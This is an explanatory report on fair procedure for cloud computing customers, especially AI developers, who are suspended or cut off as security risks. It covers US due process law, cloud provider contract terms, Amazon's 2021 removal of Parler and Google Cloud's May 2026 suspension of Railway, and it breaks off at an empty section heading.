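# Due process for cloud computing customers cut off as security or safety risks

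## What it means to be denied cloud computing, and what fair procedure consists of

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage and networking from data centers that another company owns and runs. Companies that build artificial intelligence rely on it heavily because training a large model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and running the finished model for the public requires additional chips every day. People in the industry call this processing power compute. A denial of compute is any decision that keeps a customer from using it. A provider may refuse a new customer, suspend an existing one (stopping service while the contract continues), or terminate the contract.

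Many customers are denied cloud computing because of unpaid bills. Denials on security or safety grounds are harder to handle fairly, because the customer may not have done any harm yet and whoever made the decision may be unwilling to show the evidence. Due process, the legal term for fair procedure, means giving the customer notice, reasons, a chance to respond, an impartial reviewer, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

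### What an AI developer rents

*Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), divides cloud services into two layers. The lower layer consists of raw processing, storage and networking, and the upper layer consists of services for building, testing and running applications. A small number of customers, mainly developers of AI models, rent AI chips. A developer that uses only the lower layer can in principle move its software to any data center with similar chips. One that has built on the upper layer has written its software around a single provider's tools and must rewrite part of it before leaving.

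The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. It blamed the fees that providers charge for moving data out, features and interfaces that differ between clouds, and staff skills that do not transfer. The figure describes customers who could have stayed, so it does not measure how long a forced move takes, but an expelled customer faces the same obstacles all at once. Amazon and Microsoft have since undertaken to drop the data fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The waiver does not help a customer who can no longer log in to fetch the data. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching somewhat.

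A customer that is cut off also loses access to chips, which large developers reserve years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must pay even though its own customers can leave. Even large developers are not guaranteed supply. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites an agreement under which Anthropic rents capacity in two data-center clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side may cancel it. It is hard to say how easily a smaller developer could replace lost chips in late 2026. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that struggle to lease enough capacity,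 while brokers quoted in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describe others that leased too much.

When a developer loses access to cloud computing, training stops. The developer can resume from the last saved copy of the model if it kept one somewhere else. If the model is already in public use, the developer's customers lose service too, although they have no dealings with whoever made the decision.

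### Who flags a customer, and for what

Providers and governments flag customers on four main grounds: suspected abuse or fraud, such as a stolen payment card or attacks launched from the rented machines; the customer's ownership or nationality; a match with a name on a sanctions list; and fear that someone will misuse the model the customer is building. An innocent customer can rebut some of these far more easily than others. For example, company records will usually clear up a mistaken name match, but no document can prove that a model will never be useful to a hacker.

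The provider may also be unable to tell whether a customer's model is dangerous. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue for identity checks on the largest users and note that providers already measure each customer's compute for billing. The amount of compute can indicate a project's scale and potential risk, but it does not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes encryption services at Amazon, Microsoft and Google that can keep the provider from reading what the customer computes.

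A provider can deny service on its own initiative, under terms the customer accepted when signing up. A government can do it by putting the customer on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom suppliers may send US-controlled items only with a license. It could also order a provider to close an account. The US Commerce Department proposed such a power in January 2024. Allison and Triolo (2024) explained in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that these "special measures" would have applied to malicious actors and to customers in a country with a history of sponsoring hacking. They expected other governments to be wary of a power to cut off AI customers when outsiders could not see how officials would use it. Lu similarly objects that the draft's reporting duty for models with dangerous capabilities did not specify who would judge those capabilities,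 or how. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI provisions in January 2025.

Often the two kinds of decision mix, and a company applies a government rule as it understands it. Banks have long done this. Rusaviainvest, a Moscow dealer in aircraft parts, wired $1.4 million toward a used airplane it had agreed to buy in 2016. Two banks that were passing the money along blocked it under US sanctions regulations. The Treasury twice refused to release the money and never identified the sanctioned person it had found to have an interest in the deal, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Challenge to OFAC Blocking Order*. A customer in that position may not get reasons from either the company or the government.

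### Why the Constitution binds governments and not providers

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth binds the states in the same way. Private companies have no such duty. The Supreme Court restated this distinction between government and private bodies in 2019, in a free-speech dispute between two producers and the private nonprofit that runs Manhattan's public-access television channels. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* notes that the justices were sharply divided, but the majority held that the nonprofit was not a "state actor", meaning a body that the Constitution treats as part of government.

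The same reasoning applies almost unchanged to cloud providers. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019, via Justia) holds that a government license, contract or monopoly does not make a company a state actor, nor does heavy regulation. The company would have to perform a function that has traditionally belonged to government alone, and renting out computers is not one. So even a provider that dominates its market and holds large public contracts owes its customers only what its contracts with them and ordinary statutes require.

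Howe, a legal journalist, explains in her account of the ruling that an exception covers private parties who act on the government's behalf. This might help a customer whose provider closed an account purely on an official's instructions. Lu discusses a related question: when a provider that monitors its customers becomes a government agent under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Lu finds the argument strongest where the provider has no purpose of its own for the monitoring. A provider that cuts off a suspicious customer will usually have its own purpose, if only to avoid fines. In that case, the customer would do better to challenge the agency that wrote the rule or made the listing.

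### Foreign companies

A foreign company may have no constitutional claim even against the government. The main authority is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered two groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations. The court repeated its 1999 rule that a foreign entity with neither property nor presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. It then found that the National Council had both, based on an office in Washington's National Press Building and an alleged small bank account. Nobody had proved that the account existed, but the court accepted a plausible allegation because the group had never had a hearing at which to prove it.

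Foreign ownership alone does not prevent a company from winning a due process claim. Ralls Corporation was a Delaware company with two Chinese owners. President Obama blocked its purchase of four Oregon wind-farm companies in 2012, but Squire Patton Boggs (2014) reports that it won its due process claim. Rusaviainvest lost in part because it had no ties to the United States, although its money had been stuck in American banks. Fulmen, another foreign company under US sanctions, failed for the same reason, according to Willkie (2020).

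None of these cases concerned compute, but they suggest how a court would treat different AI developers. A developer with a US subsidiary that signs the contracts is in a similar position to Ralls. One with a prepaid balance or data stored in a US data center can at least argue that it has property in the United States. One that rents an American provider's servers in Asia through a local reseller has very little to support a due process claim.

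Such a company may still be able to invoke the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Courts heard claims under the Act from both Fulmen and Rusaviainvest, and both companies lost. Under the Act's lenient standard, the agency must have examined the relevant facts and given a satisfactory explanation. In Rusaviainvest's case, the judge found that explanation in classified material the company never saw.

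### The parts of fair procedure

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court listed what a state must provide before it ends someone's welfare payments: timely notice with reasons, a chance to confront witnesses and argue in person, a lawyer if the recipient wants one, an impartial decider, a decision based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and a statement of the reasons for that decision. Courts have seldom required as much since. For a compute denial, seven parts of fair procedure are the most useful. Two of them, the deadline and the remedy, come from later cases about how long a wrongful loss lasts and whether anyone compensates for it.

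| Part | Question to ask of a denial | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did the customer hear of it before it took effect? | The customer learns from the outage |
| Reasons | Did the decider name the rule and the facts? | A bare reference to "terms of service" or "national security" |
| Access to evidence | Could the customer, or a lawyer with security clearance, see the material? | The court alone sees it |
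| Chance to answer | Could the customer put in documents and argument while they could still change the outcome? | A form that returns an automatic reply |
| Independent reviewer | Did someone other than the original decider look again? | The same team rereads its own file |
| Deadline | Does a rule fix when the answer must come? | "Under review", with no date |
| Remedy | Does a customer who wins get back access, data and money? | Access only |

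The parts of fair procedure depend on one another. The D.C. Circuit described a terrorism statute that allowed court review, but only of a file that the designated group could not add to and that could include secret evidence. Such review can catch formal errors, such as a missing signature, but little else. The government also argued that the State Department had to consult other departments before designating a group, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for notifying the group.

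A procedure can still be fair when some of the evidence is secret. *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014) explains that Ralls was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The Transnational Litigation Blog describes a 2012 ruling by another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, that went further. Under that ruling, the government should provide an unclassified summary if it would help, or let a lawyer with clearance read the file if that is feasible.

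### How much procedure, and when

American courts decide how much of this a person is owed by a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered. It sent him its reasons and let him reply in writing before the payments stopped, but he could have an oral hearing only afterwards. The Court found this sufficient. It weighed three things:

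1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure gets the answer wrong, and how far an added safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The test governs official decisions only, though it serves equally well as a yardstick for a provider's.

In weighing the private interest in Eldridge's case, the Court treated the worker's loss as one of delay, because a worker who won on appeal received all the missed payments, and it tolerated a wait of more than a year. A cloud provider can refund the fee for a month when the customer couldn't use its chips, but it can't restore the lost time. How much that loss matters depends largely on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Being cut off by one provider inconveniences a developer who has contracts with two others, but a startup with everything in one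 cloud is closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, who stood to lose what they lived on while they waited. A court might well give less weight to a company's survival than to a family's, however.

The risk of error depends on the reason for the cutoff. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court trusted written procedure because the question was narrow and doctors could document the answer. Questions about ownership, payment fraud and name matches are mostly similar, and giving customers a few days to send in records would prevent many mistakes with little burden. Feared misuse is a prediction, often based on usage figures alone. A written exchange may not be enough in those cases, and a conversation between engineers on both sides would probably help more than a formal hearing.

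The argument for cutting off a customer before giving notice rests on the government's interest. The counterterrorism order at issue in *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* omitted advance notice because a warned organization could move its money at once. A warned compute customer could likewise copy its model elsewhere or finish an attack it had begun. This is a good argument for cutting off an attack in progress. It is weaker for a training run with months to go, because a provider can shut off compute at any stage, as Heim and Egan stress, and a week's notice gives the customer at most another week of computing and a chance to copy what already exists.

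Under the D.C. Circuit's workable default, the government must give notice before it acts unless it shows a particular need to withhold notice, and it can keep classified material secret in either case. The judges found it especially hard to see how warning a group already on the list and facing renewal could do harm. For cloud computing, suspending a customer's access while preserving its data, with a hearing within days, gives most of the security of termination and leaves far less to repair if the decision was wrong.

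### Why most flagged customers can be harmless

Suppose a hypothetical provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are dangerous. Its automated screen catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and both rates would be respectable in practice. The screen flags 18 dangerous customers, misses 2, and also flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 1,018 flagged customers are dangerous. If the provider denied service to all of them and they all appealed, a perfect reviewer would reverse about 98% of the denials.

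Most flagged customers are harmless because dangerous customers are rare, and a better screen only partly fixes this. With a tenth as many false alarms, it would still flag about 100 harmless customers along with the 18 dangerous ones. Suppose instead that a human reviewer checks each flagged customer before anyone loses service, clearing 95% of the harmless customers and wrongly clearing 5% of the dangerous ones. About 50 harmless customers and 17 dangerous ones would then lose service. The review would spare about 950 harmless customers and let about one dangerous customer keep service. Whether that is a good trade depends on what that dangerous customer could do.

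The arithmetic applies to mass screening. A government that investigates companies one at a time before listing them starts with a much higher proportion of real threats. Its error rate could therefore be far lower, but nobody can know whether it is without a procedure that reveals errors.

### Measuring how well a system corrects itself

A system's correctability is its capacity to find and undo its own mistakes, and four measures capture most of it.

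Time to reasons runs from the cutoff to the first explanation specific enough to dispute. Time to decision should also run from the cutoff, rather than from the appeal, because the loss begins with the cutoff. Counting from the appeal can understate the wait. In Eldridge's day, a claimant waited 10 to 11 months from requesting a hearing to getting a decision, but more than a year from the last payment, because claimants had to go through another round of review before requesting a hearing.

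The reversal rate is easy to misuse because it depends on which cases are counted. The parties in Eldridge's case gave the U.S. Supreme Court rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same program. The high figure counted only people who had pursued their appeals to a late stage. Across all denials the rate was 12.2%, and it fell to 3.3% when the government left out mistakes corrected in the first, faster round of review. The Court also noted that claimants could submit new evidence during the process, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision had been careless. At the invented provider, if only 50 of the 1,000 harmless customers appealed and all of them won, the reversal rate would be 100% of appeals but about 5% of denials, and 950 mistakes would stand. A low reversal rate per denial can mean that decisions are accurate or that few people know they can appeal.

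Loss restored is the part of the damage that a customer recovers by successfully challenging the cutoff. Eldridge would have recovered every missed payment if he had won. A cloud customer may regain access within hours with its data intact, or it may win only after a year, when the chips it had reserved have gone to someone else and its own users have left.

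## Provider contracts and Amazon's removal of Parler in 2021

Constitutional due process does not bind private companies, so a customer whose provider cuts it off has to look first to its contract for protection. Most customers accept the provider's standard agreement online without negotiating. A federal judge in Seattle interpreted one of these agreements in January 2021, after Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, stopped hosting the social network Parler.

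### Four standard contracts

The table compares three large cloud providers with CoreWeave, which rents out mainly AI chips. It draws on AWS's customer agreement, updated in June 2026; Google Cloud's terms of April 2026; Microsoft's online subscription agreement, in use since March 2019; and CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure | CoreWeave |
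|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible liability, suspected fraud, material breach, unpaid bills | Policy violation, threat to the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal need, unpaid bills | Policy or contract violation, risk of unauthorized access to data, unpaid bills | Violation of the terms, unpaid bills |
| Notice of suspension | At the moment of suspension | 24 hours to fix a policy violation; none in urgent cases | Beforehand, unless urgent | None required for a violation |
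| Reasons promised in the suspension clause | No | On request in urgent cases, unless the law forbids it | No | No |
| Appeal promised in the suspension clause | No | No, but company guidance offers one | No | No |
| Time to retrieve data | 30 days after termination, but not after termination for cause | No set period after termination | None if a suspension stays unresolved for 60 days | Up to 30 days after the account closes |
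| Money | At most 12 months' fees; no lost profits | At most 12 months' fees; no lost profits | At most 12 months' fees; no lost profits | Refund for the unused part of a canceled reservation, less a deduction |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Courts of Santa Clara County, California | Courts of Washington State | CoreWeave decides from its logs, which the customer may audit |

The AWS agreement lets AWS suspend a customer without advance warning, "immediately upon notice", if it reasonably determines that one of the agreement's grounds for suspension applies. The notice can be an email, which counts as received once AWS sends it, even if the customer never sees it. A suspended customer still owes any fees that AWS chooses to bill. The suspension clause was still in the version dated August 14, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

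AWS normally keeps a departing customer's data in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying its bills. Customers do not get those 30 days if AWS terminates them for breach, or to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". A request is less than an order, so a blameless customer could in principle lose both its service and its contractual right to retrieve its data because of an official's phone call. Every customer also warrants that neither it nor its owner is on a sanctions list or the Entity List, so a government listing puts the customer in breach of contract.

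Google Cloud asks a customer that violates its acceptable use policy to fix the problem, and may suspend the customer if 24 hours pass without a fix. But another clause allows immediate suspension for any breach of the agreement's use restrictions, which include a ban on violating the same policy. Read literally, the terms let Google skip the 24 hours for any violation of the policy. A court might reject that reading because it would make the 24-hour rule pointless, but a customer would have to sue to find out. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a further change in September that lets Google terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's breach is incurable. Customers previously had 30 days to cure any breach. The 24-hour rule was still in the October version, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

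Google is the only one of the four that promises to explain an urgent suspension if the customer asks. It also has an appeal process that is not part of the contract. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* says that algorithms flag suspicious projects and that an email will explain why. The *Project suspension guidelines* say that the email also tells the owner how to appeal. The customer's workloads stop during the suspension, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months.

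Google says it aims to review appeals within two business days, but some customers wait far longer. Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, reported hearing nothing for more than eight days after a suspension over suspected intrusion attempts. *Paid project suspended ~3.5 weeks, appeal unanswered* (2026) is a similar complaint from a user who had lost access to Google's Gemini models. Two forum posts cannot establish the usual wait, but they illustrate the weakness of an appeal that exists only in guidance, because a customer cannot sue over a deadline that is not in the contract.

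Microsoft limits the scope of a suspension more than the other providers do. It promises to suspend only the minimum necessary part of the service, and only for as long as needed. For a developer with one hacked machine, this could matter more than any appeal, because the rest of its work can continue. A suspended customer has 60 days to "fully address the reasons for the suspension", although Microsoft does not promise to explain those reasons. After that, Microsoft may terminate the subscription and delete the data immediately.

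A UK procurement copy of the newer Microsoft Customer Agreement has different terms. Microsoft gives 30 days' notice before most suspensions, but it may also suspend or terminate if it reasonably believes that continuing would expose it to penalties under trade law. Customers of Microsoft's own AI services have less protection. The *For Online Services* terms let Microsoft limit their access if it reasonably believes they broke its rules, and the clause on AI services does not mention notice.

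CoreWeave's public terms give an AI developer the least protection. CoreWeave may suspend access to reserved chips as soon as it discovers a material violation, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets it act against uses that the policy does not list. If it cancels the reservation, it refunds the unused months but reprices the months already used at on-demand rates. For example, if a customer prepaid $12 million for a year, lost access halfway through, and on-demand prices were 50% higher, CoreWeave would owe $6 million for the second half but deduct an extra $3 million for the first, leaving a refund of $3 million.

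One sentence in CoreWeave's terms commits the company to settling disputes in good faith from its logs and other records, and to letting the customer audit those records. None of the other three providers offers comparable access to evidence. However, the sentence appears in a passage about credits for downtime, so a suspended customer might not be able to rely on it.

### What a large customer can negotiate

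Large customers sign individual contracts, most of them secret. One exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator with some figures blacked out. Its suspension clause has only three grounds: emergency maintenance, the security of CoreWeave's or its suppliers' systems, and a government demand that requires suspension. An ordinary policy violation would breach the contract but is not a ground for suspension under that clause. If a government demands a suspension, CoreWeave must tell Meta as soon as it legally can, so that Meta can ask a court for protection before the service stops.

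In its contract with CoreWeave, Meta obtained a shorter list of grounds for suspension and time to go to court, which is useful to a company with a large legal department. But even Meta did not obtain an independent reviewer. CoreWeave may suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" and without liability.

### How AWS removed Parler

Parler was a social network with light moderation and a mostly conservative following. AWS had hosted it since 2018 under the standard agreement. From mid-November 2020, AWS sent Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it later put the total at 98. According to AWS, Parler's chief executive admitted that the site had a backlog of 26,000 unreviewed reports about content, and the company planned to rely on volunteers for moderation.

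On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Google removed Parler from its app store on January 8, and Apple followed on January 9. That day, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 10. AWS explained why, quoted some posts from Parler, and offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move.

AWS gave Parler more procedure than the contract required. It provided reasons and evidence, and Parler had weeks to respond to complaints about particular posts. But Parler had little more than a day's warning of the suspension, and nobody outside AWS reviewed the decision before it took effect.

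Parler sued on January 11 and asked for an order restoring its service while the case went on. It made three claims:

1. AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.
2. AWS had broken the contract by failing to give 30 days' notice.
3. AWS had unlawfully interfered with Parler's business relationships with its current and future users.

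Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to grant the order on January 21. She noted that Parler was not making a First Amendment claim, which it could bring only against a government.

### How the judge read the contract

Parler relied on a clause that let either side terminate for a material breach that remained uncured 30 days after notice. The judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately, with no chance to cure, if it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right whenever a customer was in breach. Any breach therefore allowed AWS to suspend or terminate at once, so it made no difference whether AWS had suspended or terminated Parler. Customers were guaranteed 30 days to cure a breach only if AWS chose to terminate under the first clause.

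Parler had not denied that it was in breach when AWS acted, so the ruling has limited relevance to a customer who has done nothing wrong. But the contract requires only that AWS *reasonably* determine that a ground for suspension exists. Even a mistaken suspension can therefore comply with the contract if the evidence looked convincing at the time.

AWS has since narrowed the clause on which Parler lost. Under the June 2026 agreement, when AWS has a right to suspend a customer, it may terminate immediately only if the problem cannot be remedied or if 30 days have passed since the suspension without a remedy. AWS may also now suspend for breach only if the breach is *material*. A customer in Parler's position would probably still go offline as quickly as Parler did, but it could argue more strongly that the contract continued for another month.

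### Why the judge refused an injunction

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. To get one before trial, a party normally has to show that it will probably win, that without the order it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts in the western states accept serious questions on the merits instead of a probable win if the party asking would suffer much more without the order than the other side would with it.

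Parler did not meet even the lower standard. The judge found its evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter very weak. Parler argued that AWS treated Twitter more leniently even though violent messages circulated there too. AWS answered that it did not host Twitter's feed, so it had nothing to suspend. The interference claim failed largely because Parler offered little beyond speculation that AWS had an improper purpose.

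Parler also argued that the suspension could destroy it, but it had conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. A court may deny a cloud customer an injunction because damages are available later, even though the contract rules out most of those damages. When weighing hardship and the public interest, the judge refused to make AWS host violent content so soon after the attack on the Capitol. A developer whose training run had stopped over a mistaken fraud alert would have a far more sympathetic case on both factors.

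The court ruled ten days after the suspension, which is fast for litigation, but Parler stayed offline until February 15, when it returned with a smaller hosting company. In early March it dropped the federal suit and filed a longer one in a Washington state court, adding claims such as defamation and breach of good faith. The federal suit therefore never reached trial, and the January order was only a preliminary ruling on a hurried record.

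Parler never regained its earlier prominence. Apple readmitted the app in 2021 and Google in 2022. That year, Parler's parent company bought a cloud business, Dynascale, and a plan to sell Parler to the musician Ye collapsed. Starboard bought the network in April 2023 and took it offline. It relaunched under other owners in 2024.

### What a US customer can still claim

Breach of contract is the most direct claim. It is strongest where the provider broke a specific promise, such as Google's 24 hours or Microsoft's commitment to suspend only what is necessary. Damages may be small, however, because AWS and Google can each end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. A customer dropped overnight may be able to show only that it lost a month of service. All three large providers also exclude liability for lost profits, which may be most of the loss for a developer with paying users.

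In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot cap damages for willful injury, though it can for a simple breach. For accounts in the European Union, AWS's contract itself lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct.

An American AWS customer must also take its claim to arbitration. The arbitrator can order AWS to restore service, as a court could, but the parties have only limited rights to appeal. Arbitrators' decisions are seldom public, so one customer's victory does little to help later customers.

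American contracts carry an implied duty of good faith, which Washington's Supreme Court has interpreted narrowly. In *Badgett v. Security State Bank* (1991), it held that the duty adds no obligations to those the parties agreed on. In *Rekhter v. Department of Social and Health Services* (2014), it held that the duty does apply when a contract gives one side discretion over a term. A customer could therefore argue that AWS must use its discretion honestly and for a proper purpose, but would find it much harder to argue that good faith entitles it to an appeal that the contract never mentions.

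An antitrust claim requires either an agreement that restrains competition or the abuse of monopoly power. The Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a business may generally choose its customers. It made an exception in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) for a dominant company that gave up a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival, but in 2004 it described that case as near the outer limit of liability. An AI developer could have a better claim than Parler did, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models that compete with those of their cloud customers. The developer would still have to prove market power, which is difficult while several large providers compete.

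A customer claiming interference with business must prove that the cutoff made it lose users, that the provider intended to disrupt those relationships, and that the provider had an improper purpose or used improper means. Exercising a contractual right in good faith usually doesn't count as either. The claim might succeed if internal messages showed that the provider had invented a security concern to get rid of a competitor, but the customer wouldn't see those messages until well into a lawsuit.

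### The protection of section 230

Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not legally the publisher of what other people post. It is also immune from liability when it acts in good faith to restrict material it considers violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The law covers any service that lets multiple users reach a computer server, which is broad enough to include cloud hosts. AWS invoked section 230 against Parler, but the judge rejected Parler's request without relying on it.

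The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has limited section 230 immunity. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) and *Calise v. Meta* (2024), it let claims based on a company's own promises proceed. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), it refused immunity to a company that had allegedly blocked a competitor's software for commercial reasons. A customer therefore has a reasonable answer to a section 230 defense when suing a provider for cutting off service without the promised notice, or for using security as a pretext to remove a rival.

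The statute is also a poor fit for training runs. Congress wrote it for services that carry other people's content, as Parler did. A provider that cuts off a developer because of its ownership or the size of its training run is not obviously restricting access to objectionable material. The provider would have a stronger defense if it had suspended a public chatbot for its output, though it is unsettled whether such output counts as someone else's content.

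### The case for discretion, and for giving reasons

Providers need to move fast against some abuse. Someone with a stolen payment card can run up a large bill in hours, and an attacker can use rented machines against hospitals or other customers of the same cloud. Requiring a hearing before a cutoff would protect the abusers and leave their victims exposed. But urgency only justifies delaying the explanation. Once the machines are off, the provider has time to give its reasons, and Google's promise to do so on request suggests that a large provider can meet this obligation.

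US sanctions law also allows civil penalties against a company that did not know it was dealing with a sanctioned party, so a provider has good reason to suspend service first and check afterwards. Sometimes the law forbids the provider to tell the customer about an investigation. Outside those cases, the main legal risk in explaining a suspension is that the customer will quote the explanation in a lawsuit, which is a weak reason for silence when the contract already caps what the customer can win.

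The concern that explanations help evaders deserves more weight, because a fraudster who learns that a provider noticed a mismatch between his card and his location will fix it next time. The risk depends on how much the provider reveals. A provider can tell a customer that a particular machine scanned thousands of outside computers between two and three in the morning, and which rule this broke, without disclosing how it noticed. That tells an innocent customer which machine to check for an intruder and gives a guilty one almost no new information. Suspicions based on patterns across many accounts are harder to explain safely, but the provider could at least name the type of concern and the documents that would resolve it.

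Withholding the reasons for a suspension is also less effective against determined evaders than it seems, because they can open many accounts and learn by comparing which ones survive. An honest company has one account, and its business may depend on it.

Providers value the freedom to choose their customers, and a general duty to serve everyone would make it harder to refuse reckless ones. The standard contracts already protect that freedom, since AWS and Google can end them on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. An immediate security suspension is different because it rests on a factual claim about the customer that perhaps only the customer can disprove. Writing individual explanations for thousands of suspensions would cost money, and many of those suspended are obvious fraudsters. A provider could limit the cost by sending everyone a short automated notice of the rule, resource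 and time involved, and writing detailed explanations only for established customers who dispute a suspension.

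## Google Cloud's mistaken suspension of Railway in May 2026

Parler knew a day ahead that it would go offline and why, but Railway says it had no such warning when Google Cloud suspended its main account on May 19, 2026. Developers give Railway their code, and Railway runs it and puts it on the internet. It has more than three million users, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Railway is a hosting company, not an AI developer, but an AI developer that rents machines from Google could lose them in the same way.

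### How the outage unfolded

The times below, all in UTC, come from Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026), which Railway published soon afterwards.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:22 | Railway files a ticket of the highest priority and contacts its Google account manager |
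| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines stay off and the disks stay out of reach |
| 22:35 | Services that Railway runs outside Google begin to fail |
| 23:54 | The last disks come back |
| 01:38 | The network carries traffic again |
| 02:55 | Users can open Railway's dashboard |
| 06:14 | Railway considers service restored and keeps watching |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident |

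Railway employees gave different times for the start of the suspension. Khanduri and De Arkland put it at 22:20, a minute after Railway's engineers had supposedly found it and ten minutes after the first failures. *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026) reports that Angelo Saraceno, another Railway employee, put it at around 22:00. Google may have shut services off in stages, or someone at Railway may have copied a time from the wrong log. The suspension lasted 9 minutes if it began at 22:20, and at least 19 if it caused the first failures. In either case, the great majority of the outage came after Google had reversed its decision.

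### Reversing a decision and repairing the harm

A provider can reverse a decision by withdrawing it, but repair means putting the customer back where it would have been without the decision. At Railway, repair took about eight hours.

The suspension shut off the disks that held the data, the machines that ran the programs, and the network that connected them. Restoring the account did not switch them back on. The first disk returned 40 minutes after the account did, and the last 45 minutes after that. Railway then waited more than an hour and a half for Google's network. Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that they were still waiting for Google to confirm whether the delay was on its side.

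Railway's own restart took up most of the time after 01:38. Its engineers paused new deployments so that the queued work would not overwhelm the system. Railway's servers had also lost their stored data and sent so many requests to GitHub, where most of Railway's users keep their code, that GitHub began to limit those requests. GitHub had nothing to do with the suspension, but its limit prevented some users from logging in for a while.

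Google could not undo some of the harm. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* reports that users could not fetch their own database backups while the dashboard was down, and quotes a business customer who made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure. If Railway was on Google's standard terms, it could not recover the profit it lost.

An AI developer that kept its saved models only on Google's disks could not have copied a model to another cloud and resumed training there until those disks were available again.

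Deletion is harder to reverse than suspension. In 2024 Google accidentally deleted the entire private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because Google staff had left one setting blank (The Stack, *Google Cloud goes rogue again*, 2026). The error had nothing to do with security enforcement, but after any deletion the customer depends on whatever copies it has elsewhere. A provider that wants to be able to repair its mistakes should therefore keep a suspended customer's data intact and record which machines were running, so that it can restart them in the right order.

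### Why services outside Google failed too

Railway also ran software on its own hardware and on AWS. Those machines kept running throughout Google's suspension, but nobody could reach them.

When someone visits a site hosted by Railway, the request first reaches an edge proxy, a machine that looks up where the site is running and forwards the request there. The proxies get the list of site locations from Railway's control plane, the central software that manages the service, and keep a temporary copy. The control plane ran in Google Cloud, so when Google suspended Railway's account, the proxies could use only the copies they already had. Once these expired, the proxies began responding that the sites did not exist. At the worst point, everything Railway hosted was unreachable in every region.

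Railway ran its databases in several separate Google facilities and had redundant connections between Google, AWS and its own hardware. These ordinary precautions guard against a fire or a broken cable, but an account suspension cuts off every Google facility at once. The only protection against that is a second account with another company that can keep the service running without the first.

Railway accepted responsibility for that weakness. According to Sharwood, Railway had decided in 2024 to move much of its infrastructure out of Google Cloud after earlier trouble there. The Stack reports that it left its central database and control software on Google Cloud because it considered the risk acceptable. After the outage, Railway announced that it would spread the database across AWS and its own hardware and keep Google only as a backup.

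Railway's design explains why the damage spread so far, but it has no bearing on whether Google should have suspended the account. Expecting every customer to prepare as Railway now intends to would also be unreasonable. Running a second copy of everything costs money, and an AI developer that has reserved scarce chips with one provider may not find an equivalent set elsewhere at a price it can afford.

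### What Google has said about the cause

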